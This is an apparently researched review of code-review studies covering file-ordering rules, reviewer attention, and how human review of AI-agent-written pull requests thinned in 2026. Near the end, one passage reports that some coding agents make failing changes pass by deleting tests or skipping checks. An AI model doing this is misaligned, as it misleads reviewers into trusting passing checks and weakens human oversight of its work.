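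Total review time was the best predictor of how many defects people found in the working-memory experiment, but it didn't predict detection at all in the file-position experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the model. People who take longer may be slower readers rather than more careful ones. If so, the extra time would help them less. A stronger test would randomly assign participants different amounts of review time.

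### What the model leaves out

The model treats λ as constant, although it probably varies with the reviewer, the defect and the point in the review. Attention decrement would lower λ for later files. If λ fell from 0.1 to 0.06 by the last file, the same ten minutes of reading would give a detection rate of 45% instead of 63%.

Reviewers also don't spend a fixed amount of time on every change. In the working-memory experiment, they spent about three times as long on the large changes as on the small one, but the large changes had 8 to 16 times as many lines, so they spent less time per line. Time per file fell much less, from 4.2 minutes on the small change to between 3.4 and 3.8 minutes on the large ones, but it is a poor measure when files differ in length.

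Delocalised defects don't fit the formula, because the reviewer has to read both files and connect them. A reviewer who stops after the first file can't find the defect, however long they spend on that file.

Finally, the model does not account for what the reviewer learns along the way. Someone who has read how the shop calculates discounts can check the invoice code faster and knows which format to expect, so λ may be higher for later files. This would offset some of the disadvantage of being last, by an amount that depends on which files came before.

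## Ways of ordering files and what they achieve

If reviewers read the first files more carefully than the last, and understand some files better after reading others, a tool could help by choosing a good order. Researchers have studied several ordering rules, some that put the files most likely to need attention first and others that try to make the change easier to follow.

An invented example shows how much the orderings produced by these rules differ. Suppose the discount pull request, titled "Give regular customers a discount", changes 12 lines in `Invoice.java`, 40 in `Discount.java` and 60 in `DiscountTest.java`.

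| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | Invoice | Discount | DiscountTest |
| Largest change first | DiscountTest | Discount | Invoice |
| Tests first | DiscountTest | Invoice | Discount |
| Most similar to the description first | Discount | DiscountTest | Invoice |
| Related files together | Discount | Invoice | DiscountTest |

A sixth rule uses a program that learns from past reviews to predict which files need attention, so its order depends on those reviews.

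Researchers have judged rules for ordering files by three outcomes. Some check whether a rule would have placed the files that received comments near the top. Others count the comments that reviewers write when they see the new order. Only a few count the defects that reviewers find, the outcome a team would most like to know.

### Alphabetical order

In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 1,355 developers, 10.2% (109 of the 1,069 who answered the question) called alphabetical order optimal, although 42.4% follow it. 53.9% called it suboptimal and 35.9% were neutral. Developers who follow the order rated it no better than those who don't.

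The 10.2% figure exaggerates dissatisfaction with alphabetical order, because reviewers can be content with a default without thinking it the best order. Rahman and colleagues counted neutral answers as acceptance when they analysed what makes alphabetical order acceptable to reviewers, and by that definition 46% accept it.

Most of the 63.9% whom the paper's abstract describes as concerned about missing bugs answered only "maybe". One of the figures behind this claim is also wrong. The paper gives 62.8% as the share of people following alphabetical order who answered "yes" or "maybe", but that is the share who answered "maybe" alone, and the two answers together make 70.6%.

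Rahman and colleagues sorted the 1,076 explanations that people gave into themes. The most common, with 293 explanations, was that alphabetical order is predictable. Some code editors list files in the same way, so reviewers know where to find a file and can easily go back to it. One respondent wrote that the order was not optimal, "but at least it's predictable". In another 203 explanations, people said the order is good enough for small or routine reviews, where the reviewer will read every file anyway.

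Two developers interviewed for *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) gave another reason to follow the file list from top to bottom. They said it lets them be sure they have seen every file, whereas someone who jumps around may skip one.

The most common complaint, made in 214 explanations, was that alphabetical order doesn't match the order in which reviewers want to read, which often starts with the main logic. Some respondents said they had written a comment only to find that a later file made it irrelevant. Others found it hard to check whether the tests cover a change when the tests are far from the code. The respondents chose to answer a survey about file order, so they probably care about it more than most developers do.

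### Largest change first

One rule orders files by the total number of lines added and deleted, largest first. Bagirov and colleagues tested this and other rules on 9,475 past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA from January 2020 to February 2023, each with at least two changed files and at least one comment. They worked out where each rule would have placed the files with comments. The average review had 14.8 changed files, of which 1.7 received comments.

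Each order received three scores. The first, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first file with a comment, averaged over all reviews. A review scores 1 if that file comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.25 if fourth. The second, nDCG, counts every file with comments, gives more credit for those near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect order. The third, precision at 10, is the share of the first ten files that received comments.

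| Order | Mean reciprocal rank | nDCG | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.491 | 0.607 | 0.278 |
| Alphabetical | 0.538 | 0.646 | 0.285 |
| Largest change first | 0.560 | 0.657 | 0.283 |

The score for random order is an average calculated over all possible shuffles, as no reviewer saw a random list. Alphabetical order did better than random order on all three measures, although a file's name shouldn't indicate whether it needs a comment. Bagirov and colleagues conclude that reviewers favour files near the top of the list, which agrees with the weak correlation they found between a file's position and its number of comments (−0.121). Part of the difference could come from what the files contain, because test files tend to come late in alphabetical order and receive fewer comments.

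Putting the largest change first did slightly better than alphabetical order on the first two measures, with very small effect sizes of 0.06 and 0.04. The comparison puts the new rule at a disadvantage, because the reviewers had seen the files alphabetically and probably commented on some of them only because they came early. But the rule also has an advantage that is little evidence of its usefulness, because a file with 300 changed lines has more places to comment than one with 30, even if both have the same number of faults per line. The larger file also takes longer to read.

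Precision at 10 is a poor measure here because it can differ between file orders only in reviews with more than ten files. In smaller reviews, the first ten files are all the files, so every order gets the same score.

The largest improvement was for files in Kotlin, a programming language from JetBrains. Their mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.448 to 0.538, close to that of Java files, which barely changed (0.534 to 0.544). Bagirov and colleagues also looked at files that reviewers passed over at first and commented on only in a later round. These files matter most for missed defects, and the new rule placed them hardly any higher (0.364 against 0.370). There were only 235 such reviews, too few to reveal a small benefit.

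The rule also conflicts with Koru, Zhang and Mathew's advice to inspect the smallest modules first because these have the most defects per line. A reviewer who wants to reach the file most likely to have a defect might start with the largest change, while one with half an hour to find as many defects as possible might do better with several small ones. Nobody has compared the two orders in an experiment.

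### Tests first

Tests show what the code should do, so some developers read them before the code itself. A tool can apply this order by finding the test files in the list. Bouraffa and colleagues counted every file with "test" in its path as a test file, which would also include files in a folder called `latest`.

Spadini and colleagues ran the experiment on this order that Bouraffa and colleagues summarise. Its 92 participants each reviewed one or two real changes to a small open-source Java project, in which the researchers had seeded most of the defects. The software randomly assigned each review to one of three conditions: tests first, production code first, or production code only. In the first two conditions, participants had to click a button to switch to the other part.

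The researchers distinguished bugs, which make the code behave wrongly, from maintainability issues, such as a misleading variable name. These are the average shares that participants found:

| Condition | Bugs in production code | Maintainability issues in production code | Bugs in tests | Maintainability issues in tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% | 7 min 11 s |
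| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | – | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who saw the tests before the production code found more than twice as many bugs in the tests, but less than half as many maintainability issues in the production code. Only these two differences are statistically significant. The five-point drop in production bugs found is not, though Spadini and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small effects.

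The paper overstates the gain for tests. It reports an odds ratio of 3.49, or "almost 250% more chances" of finding a bug, but the model's coefficient of 1.1792 gives an odds ratio of *e*^1.1792 ≈ 3.25. The published figure seems to come from the coefficient for maintainability issues, which has an absolute value of about 1.25 (*e*^1.25 ≈ 3.49). Odds also differ from probabilities, and an increase from 17% to 40% means that reviewers found about 135% more bugs.

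Some participants who started with the production code may never have clicked through to the tests, so the 17% may reflect unopened tests as well as tests read late. The researchers could not rule this out, although their results were very similar when they counted only the part that appeared first. A list that shows all the files on one page might produce a smaller difference.

Reviewers seem to check production code for bugs whether it comes first or second, but to neglect tests that come second. A separate survey of 103 developers is consistent with this. 18% said they always or almost always start with the tests, and 40% said they never or almost never do. Many considered tests less important, and some found them too badly written to learn from. One respondent would rather have "a carefully reviewed production file with sloppy test than vice versa". Six said they start with the tests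 only when they don't know the production code well.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the project. A bug in a test can let many later mistakes through, while a misleading name mainly slows down the next developer. A team could also read the tests first and leave some maintainability issues to automated checkers, a combination that Spadini and colleagues suggest studying.

### Most similar to the description first

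A reviewer may want to begin with the file that a change is mainly about. To find this file, Bouraffa and colleagues compared each file's changes with the title and description of the pull request. They used CodeT5+, a language model trained on code, to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each file's embedding and that of the description, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and put the file with the highest value first.

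The idea draws on work by Huang and colleagues on the "salient class", the class (a unit of code in languages such as Java) whose modification causes the other changes in a commit. They trained a program to identify this class from several features, including how the classes depend on one another.

Bouraffa and colleagues measured only how often the order of reviewers' comments matched this rule. They did not test whether showing reviewers the files in this order would help. The rule also has a weakness as a way to find defects, because the description won't mention changes the author made by accident. If the author accidentally changes a payment setting, that file will probably end up near the bottom, even though it most needs a second look.

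### Related files together

*On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, the 2017 paper by Baum and colleagues, concentrates on how reviewers understand a change. Its authors interviewed 12 developers, who received the parts of a change on shuffled sheets of paper and sorted them into the best order for review. They then tested the resulting ideas in a survey of 201 people with review experience and derived six principles:

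1. Put related parts of the change as close together as possible.
2. Give information before the reviewer needs it.
3. If these two conflict, keep related parts together.
4. Treat a group of closely related parts as one unit when arranging the rest.
5. If possible, show related parts on the screen at the same time.
6. Use rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible.

The first principle had strong support. In one question, 102 of 123 people preferred an order that kept two related methods together, and 14 preferred one that separated them. For the second, 111 of 130 gave one of their best ratings to an order in which a method comes before the code that calls it. But many interviewed developers preferred to start with the calling code, so Baum and colleagues doubt that either direction is always better. For the sixth, 112 of 130 gave one of their worst ratings to an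 order that followed no sensible rule.

Gerrit's exception for header files is a small example of the second principle.

Baum and colleagues also turned the principles into a formal way of comparing orders. They treat the change as a network of changed parts linked by relationships, such as one method calling another. A group is one central part and all the parts with the same relationship to it. An order matches a group if it lists the group's parts consecutively. If developers prefer to see the called method first, a match gets a rating of 1 when the central part comes first in the group and 0 otherwise.

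Writing *M*(*A*) for the set of matches in order *A*, the theory considers *A* better than *B* in either of two cases:

- *M*(*A*) contains every match in *M*(*B*) and at least one more.
- *M*(*A*) and *M*(*B*) are the same, and no match has a lower rating in *A*.

Suppose that `Invoice.java` and a new file, `Receipt.java`, both call a method in `Discount.java`, and that the pull request also edits an unrelated help page.

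| Order | Group together? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, Invoice, Receipt, help page | Yes | 1 |
| Invoice, Discount, Receipt, help page | Yes | 0 |
| Discount, help page, Invoice, Receipt | No | – |

The theory ranks these from best to worst. A single unrelated file is enough to lose the match. This strict rule fits the survey, in which 85 of 113 people rated an order with one unrelated part in the middle as not very useful or not at all useful. After finding the matches, the procedure treats each group as a single part and looks for larger groups in the same way.

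Many orders still cannot be compared. If a change has two groups, and one order keeps only the first together while another keeps only the second together, neither has all of the other's matches. The theory also does not account for how important or risky each file is. Baum and colleagues suggest removing clearly unimportant parts from the review and arranging the rest to be understandable, whereas a rule such as largest change first is meant to put the most troublesome files at the top.

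The principles describe what developers believe would help them, and the researchers assumed these beliefs were largely correct when they derived the theory. An experiment on ordinary reading, which Baum and colleagues cite, gives some reason to doubt this assumption. In it, McNamara and colleagues found that knowledgeable readers sometimes learned more from a less coherent text, presumably because they had to think harder. A reviewer who follows a convenient path through the code might similarly become passive and miss more defects. The theory predicts that a better order never lowers the share of defects found or the number found per hour. In their later experiment on working memory, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli could not reliably conclude whether order affects the number found per hour.

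When Rahman and colleagues asked developers what file order they would like, 489 answers favored sorting files by how they depend on one another, 452 favored grouping them by module or purpose, and 405 favored starting with the most critical changes. Only 20 answers mentioned sorting by change size, the rule that Bagirov and colleagues tested on thousands of reviews.

### Predicted need for attention first

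A tool can learn from past reviews which files tend to need attention, instead of relying on one feature such as size. According to Bouraffa and colleagues, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) trained programs on the text of added and deleted lines and on information about the review process. The programs predicted which files would receive comments, which would need revision, and which would be hot spots. Olewicki and colleagues use this term for files that receive comments, need revision, or both.

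When 29 expert reviewers tried this order, they wrote 23% more comments than with files in alphabetical order. They also identified hot spots with 13% higher precision (the share of the files they singled out that were hot spots) and 8% higher recall (the share of all hot spots that they singled out).

Unlike the study of IntelliJ IDEA, this study shows how people respond to a new order. But the extra comments may not be about defects. The hot spots are a better measure because they include files that needed revision, though developers revise code for many reasons besides defects.

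Another drawback of training on past comments is that reviewers comment more on files near the top of an alphabetical list. A program that learns from those comments may overestimate how much attention such files need and put them first again. Training on later bug fixes would avoid this, but later fixes are also an imperfect sign of missed defects.

The order the 29 reviewers chose also varied a great deal with their habits and how well they knew the files, so a single predicted order may suit some reviewers much better than others.

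### Better ranking, more comments or more defects

| Rule | Better ranking of files | More comments | More defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change first | Slightly better than alphabetical | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tests first | Not measured | Not measured | More bugs in tests, fewer maintainability issues in production code |
| Most similar to the description first | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
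| Related files together | Not measured | Not measured | Undecided |
| Predicted need for attention first | Reviewers identified hot spots better | 23% more | Not measured |

A better ranking helps reviewers find more defects only if they follow the list and detect more in files near the top. Even then, the gain may be modest. Suppose the detection rate falls evenly from 57% for the first of five files to 40% for the last, the two rates from the experiment on file position. If only one of the five files has a defect, reviewers will find it 48.5% of the time when the order is random. A rule that always put that file first would raise this to 57%, and a real rule would achieve less. If all five files are equally likely to have a defect, no order helps, because moving one file up moves another down.

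Few studies count defects, perhaps because it takes so many participants to detect a small difference. If each person reviewed code with one defect, an experiment would need nearly 1,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 48.5% to 57% in the share who find it. That is about ten times as many as took part in the experiment on file position. The gain from a better order could be larger in a long change, where some reviewers never reach the last files. A better order may also save time or prevent misguided comments, which would be useful even if reviewers found no more defects.

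### What review tools offer

GitHub and Gerrit still sort files by path by default. GitHub's newer option to group changes with Copilot resembles what many respondents in the survey by Rahman and colleagues asked for, and the first principle of Baum and colleagues supports it. Under their sixth principle, reviewers should also be able to see why files are grouped together. Only three survey respondents asked for AI to order their files, but respondents were describing what they wanted, so many who asked for grouping may not mind how the tool does it.

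About 63% of respondents would like to choose the file order themselves, and about 8% were against this. The 66% in the abstract is an estimate from a statistical model. Another model estimates that only 19% of reviewers would definitely expect to give better feedback if they saw files in their preferred order, while 59% would answer "maybe".

About 41% of reviewers already change the default file order, in their heads or with other tools such as scripts, browser extensions and their own code editors. One uses a private tool that hides tests and documentation by file type. Reviewers who read the change in an editor can follow a method to its definition, but one complained that it is harder to see what has changed there.

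Bouraffa and colleagues recommend letting reviewers rearrange the file list freely and showing each file's change size in the file tree, a figure Gerrit's file list already includes. They also suggest short summaries of each file and hints about where to start. An author can already give such hints by naming the most important file in the change description and explaining which files belong together.

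## Human review of long changes written by AI

An AI coding agent takes a task in plain language, edits the files itself and can open the pull request. The reviewer gets an ordinary diff with the files in the usual order, but it may be longer, and possibly no person has read it yet. In 2026 researchers published plenty of data on the size of these changes and on who comments on them, but almost none on the share of defects that reviewers find.

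### How large the changes are

Much of the public data comes from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five AI agents opened on GitHub. Researchers usually work with the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars, almost all of them from the first seven months of 2025. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) reports the median number of changed lines for each agent. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the pull requests stayed open.

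| Agent | Pull requests | Median changed lines, no tests | Median changed lines, with tests | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 459 | 183 | 1,736 | 2 hours |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 21,799 | 39 | 133 | 1 minute |
| Copilot (GitHub) | 4,970 | 49 | 323 | 13 hours |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 139 | 852 | 54 minutes |
| Devin | 4,827 | 78 | 335 | 9 hours |

The agents differ so much that a single figure for AI-written code means little. Claude Code's pull requests with tests are 13 times as long as those from Codex. Codex also accounts for 65% of the pull requests, so a combined figure mostly describes Codex. Half of its pull requests closed within about a minute. Reading 39 lines at 400 lines an hour takes six minutes, so many developers must have read the code before the pull request existed or merged it without reading it carefully.

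*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent-written pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones from the same collection. The published effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen human pull request would touch more files than a randomly chosen agent-written one about 72% of the time, and change more lines about 66% of the time.

The typical human pull request had more commits than the typical agent-written one, even though the paper's totals give an average of 18 commits for agent-written pull requests and fewer than 5 for human ones. A few agent-written pull requests with enormous numbers of commits could explain this, as could a counting error.

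The comparison of lines is also imperfect because Ogenrwot and Businge added up the changed lines of every commit. A line that the author rewrote twice therefore counts more than once, although the reviewer sees only the final version. This inflates the size of pull requests with many commits, and most of those pull requests were human. Some of the pull requests labelled human may also not have been written by people. When Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked the same collection for *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, they removed 1,044 "human" pull requests because automated accounts or AI agents had written them.

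Company records from 2026 point the other way. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. The median labelled pull request changed 66 lines, and the median unlabelled one changed 41. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, the AI-labelled ones changed about 56% more lines. This comparison is fairer than one between strangers on GitHub, and more recent. It also covers work that developers did with AI tools, as well as pull requests that an agent submitted alone.

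In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of those asked, 47% said that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often than before AI tools, and 13% said less often.

### What larger changes do to review time

The firm Lunar Logic compared two similar projects with overlapping teams. In the earlier project, developers used AI mainly to complete lines as they typed, while in the later one Claude Code wrote all the code. The table uses the sizes from Brodzinski's *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* and an assumed reading rate of 400 lines an hour, the fastest that the Cisco study's findings support.

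| | Earlier project | Later project |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 66 lines, 10 minutes | 210 lines, 32 minutes |
| Mean | 232 lines, 35 minutes | 817 lines, 2 hours |
| 90th percentile | 600 lines, 1½ hours | 1,799 lines, 4½ hours |

The median review still takes only half an hour, but the mean determines the total workload. Reading 100 pull requests would take 58 hours in the earlier project and 204 in the later one. At 200 lines an hour, the rate Kemerer and Paulk examined, the mean review in the later project would take just over four hours, about the most time Fagan thought one person should spend inspecting in a day.

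These times are probably too high for some changes, because generated or moved lines need less reading. The mean also includes one pull request of more than 30,000 lines, which alone would add about 100 lines to the mean in a project with 300 pull requests.

The article's subtitle is "Now We Catch Fewer Bugs", but the article doesn't count bugs. Brodzinski infers the drop from the Cisco study, which can't show what share of the defects reviewers caught. The figures do show that a team would need more than three times as many reviewing hours to read the average change at the same speed, but they don't show whether the team finds those hours.

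### How many changes a person reviews

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had some human involvement.

The 15.9% is probably too low because Duma and colleagues seem to have counted only general comments. Their total of 39,122 matches the number of general comments that Watanabe and colleagues took from the same collection. Watanabe and colleagues also included 55,743 formal reviews and comments on particular lines, where reviewers usually discuss defects. After removing bots and empty records, they found that 7,408 pull requests, or 22%, had received a comment. Neither figure includes people who approved a change without writing anything.

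Who wrote the change makes less difference than these percentages suggest. Duma and colleagues also looked at projects that had both agent-written and human pull requests in the sample:

| In the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
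| Other human comments on the change, per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code. In all other projects, only about 10% of the agent-written pull requests had any human involvement, so the overall figure is low mostly because of which projects use agents heavily.

The comments differ in content. A quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failing check. Some of these instructions must follow from a defect that the person noticed, so they are not a sign of careless review. Still, people wrote about 40% fewer comments of other kinds on agent-written changes, including remarks as brief as "thanks".

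A change can also reach the project without a second person reviewing it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human-written ones. If that account belongs to the developer who gave the agent its task, the developer may have read the code carefully, but nobody independent has.

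### A company that doubled its pull requests

The study by He and colleagues provides the best evidence on how review changes over time. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had no spending limit on AI tools.

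By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Part of this rise occurred among all developers, including those who didn't use AI. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI use is associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. The researchers are more confident of the direction of this association than of its size, because developers chose when to start using AI.

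| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Review by a person with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| At least one review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company as a whole produced in early 2025, it produced about 310 in April 2026, partly because more people were contributing code. Applying the shares to these numbers shows that pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and those that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

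The number of people reviewing grew by half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment as before. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the additional changes seem to have received only an approval or no review at all.

After allowing for size, AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They needed no more rounds of review. However, in a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises, Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code.

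### Why flat revert rates prove little

He and colleagues report that the merge rate stayed essentially flat and the share of reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) declined slightly. Neither figure can establish that review remained effective.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. More importantly, a merge shows only that reviewers accepted the change, and they would accept more changes if they became less careful.

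The revert figures give the share of all pull requests that are themselves reverts. He and colleagues find that AI-labelled pull requests are 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This difference reflects who writes reverts and doesn't measure how often developers undo AI-written code.

Developers can also repair a defect instead of undoing the change that caused it. By April 2026, bug-fixing pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found that authors were about as likely to open a bug fix as a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change. But this comparison covers only fixes by the same author, and those fixes may have touched different files.

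When the number of pull requests grows, the revert rate looks lower than it is. Suppose a team reverts 2% of its changes, always a month after merging them. If it merged 1,000 changes last month and opens 1,100 pull requests this month, the 20 reverts make up only 1.8% of this month's total. Defects that take a year to surface don't appear in the rate, and the share of AI-labelled changes reached about 90% only near the end of the study.

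Reverts are also too rare to reveal a moderate decline in review quality. If 10% of merged changes contain a defect and one defect in 20 leads to a revert, the revert rate is 0.5%. If weaker reviews raised the share of defective changes to 13%, the revert rate would rise to 0.65%, which is three more reverts per 2,000 changes.

Even if code quality did hold up, human review may not be the reason. Better AI tools, tests or the automated reviewers could each have maintained it. He et al. claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, which their data support.

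### Findings that should carry over

A reviewer's limits of time and attention should be the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Someone who can carefully read 200 lines an hour doesn't read faster because an agent wrote them, and is just as likely to run out of time before the last files.

The records from 2026 fit this expectation. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%. The figures come from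 different calculations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of comments stayed fairly steady, as the number of commented reviews did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

A fall in comments per line has the same weakness as a fall in defects per line, since there may have been less to say about the additional code. These studies all rely on surveys or project records, and none of them plants the same defects in short and long AI-written changes or moves a defective file from the top of the list to the bottom. The claim that file position and change size affect the review of AI-written code is therefore a reasonable inference from experiments on human-written code, but the size of the effects could be quite different.

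### Findings that may not carry over

AI-written changes may contain different kinds of defects. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% said they now see subtly incorrect code more often and 26% less often. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the merge. Developers also reported somewhat more code that duplicates something the project already has. This delocalised defect is hard to catch in review because the existing version is usually in a file that the diff doesn't show, so reordering the changed files doesn't help. The experiment on file position tested only defects visible within one file, so it is a poor guide to either problem.

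Descriptions have improved, which helps reviewers but can also mislead them. Of those surveyed, 47% said that descriptions lack context less often than before, and 20% said more often. Ogenrwot and Businge, like Bouraffa and colleagues, used embeddings to compare each description with its diff. They found that agent-written descriptions matched their code at least as well as human-written ones. But this method measures only whether the description and the diff are about the same thing. In the online shop, a description of a discount for levels 2 to 4 would match the faulty condition `level > 2` almost perfectly. After reading a clear description, a reviewer may be less likely to notice that the code does something slightly different.

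The author can't always answer questions either. In the survey, 24% said authors could not explain or justify a change at least half the time, and 49% said this had become more common, while 26% said it had become less common. This matters most for defects that depend on intent. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the discount should be a fraction or a percentage can normally ask the author. If the author just relays the agent's answer, the reviewer learns what the code does, which they could already see, but not what the shop wanted.

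Reviewers of human-written code also benefit from the author's own checking. In Kemerer and Paulk's data, developers who checked their own code slowly removed more than half of the defects. The person reviewing an agent-written change may be its first human reader, so the change could contain defects that a human author would normally have caught.

Reviewers' trust in AI-written code is harder to assess. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had instructed the AI, but used largely the same range of checks for both. However, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, "More Code, Less Reuse", in which reviewers felt better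 about approving agent-written code even though it contained more redundancy. People may distrust AI-written code in general and still feel comfortable approving a particular change that looks tidy.

One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed used to read code less closely when a reliable colleague had written it, but now treats every change as if an intern had written it. An experiment could separate the effect of trust from that of code quality by giving all reviewers the same change and telling half of them that an AI wrote it.

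### Smaller changes and size limits

The most common advice is to ask agents for smaller changes. An agent can do this easily, for example by submitting stacked changes, a series of short pull requests that each build on the previous one. Yoshioka and colleagues recommend giving agents smaller tasks because each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging an agent-written change, but 2.7% higher odds of merging a human-written one. This suggests that long discussions of agent-written code are often about problems, but it doesn't show whether smaller tasks would prevent those problems.

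GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request when the diff touches more than five unrelated files or the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. GitHub sells a coding agent and gives no measurements of the effect of following this advice. The one-sentence test is better because it keeps related code together.

Splitting doesn't reduce the amount of reading, and in the controlled experiment on human-written changes it didn't help reviewers find more defects.

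A limit on the size of each pull request doesn't prevent reviews from becoming thinner when the number of pull requests grows. This happened at the company in the study by He and colleagues, even though its median pull request was still only 61 lines in April 2026, well within any common limit. Limiting how many lines wait for each reviewer would address the problem more directly, but it would also slow the agents down, and few managers with a target for merged pull requests will want that.

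### AI reviewers as a first pass

GitHub advises teams to let its AI tool review a change first, so that the author can fix obvious mistakes before a person spends time on it. This is sensible in principle, because an AI reviewer and a person who each find 40% of the defects would together find 64% if they worked independently.

The gain shrinks if either assumption fails. An AI reviewer may overlook the same defects as the similar model that wrote the code, though the person reading after it may catch them. If the AI finds only defects the person would have found anyway, the pair finds 40%. The person may also read less carefully because the AI has already reviewed the code. If the person's detection rate drops to 20%, the pair finds 52%, and if they stop reading altogether, the pair finds 40%.

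In practice, some changes are reviewed only by an AI. At the company, an AI reviewed 84% of pull requests and 32% had no human review, so at least 16% had an AI review but no human one.

Evidence that AI reviewers improve the outcome is weak. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. Reviews started by AI agents or involving several of them tended to reach a decision faster, but were no better in quality. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. But those who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up with the number of pull requests. Overloaded reviewers are probably the quickest to turn to AI, so this doesn't mean the tools slow people down, but it does suggest that they haven't removed the overload.

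An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it might still detect more defects in files at some positions than at others. None of these studies examines that. Researchers could seed a defect, have the AI review the same change with the files in many different orders, and count how often it reports the defect at each position. This would be much cheaper than a test with people, and each run can start afresh, so the AI doesn't remember the defect from the previous one.

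If an AI tool overlooks problems near the end of the file list, developers who use it to decide where to focus may also look there less. Of 996 developers who answered a question about how they use AI in reviews, 25% said it helps them decide which parts of a change deserve attention.

### More tests

Haque and colleagues found that the share of agent-written pull requests that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Most of the later pull requests came from Codex. The share of Codex's pull requests that added or changed a test file rose from 31% to 58% in three months, while Devin's hardly changed.

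Tests can catch defects that a tired reviewer misses, wherever the file appears in the review, but somebody should read the tests too. For every agent, the median pull request with tests was at least three times as long as the median without tests, partly because agents write tests for larger tasks. Test files usually come late in alphabetical order, so the tests in a long agent-written change may be where reviewers pay the least attention.

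The same agent usually writes both the code and the tests, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. If the agent wrongly thinks the shop's discount starts at level 3, it will write `level > 2` and a test confirming that customers at level 2 pay full price. The reviewer then sees a passing test for incorrect code. Haque and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests.

GitHub recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This rules out tests that would pass whatever the agent did, but not tests that enforce the wrong rule. GitHub also warns that some agents make a failing change pass by deleting tests or skipping checks, and advises reviewers to look at such changes first.

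### Having the author read the code first

The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated moving work from reviewers to authors among the most helpful strategies, for example by having authors revise a change with an AI reviewer before submitting it. The survey collected opinions and did not count defects, but Kemerer and Paulk's data give some support to having authors read the code themselves. The gain may be smaller when AI writes the code, because someone who only wrote the instructions knows the code less well than someone who typed it.

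Brodzinski suggests having Claude Code add explanatory notes like those some authors at Cisco wrote. If the notes at Cisco helped because writing them made authors check their own work, notes from an agent would explain the change to the reviewer but wouldn't make the developer check it.

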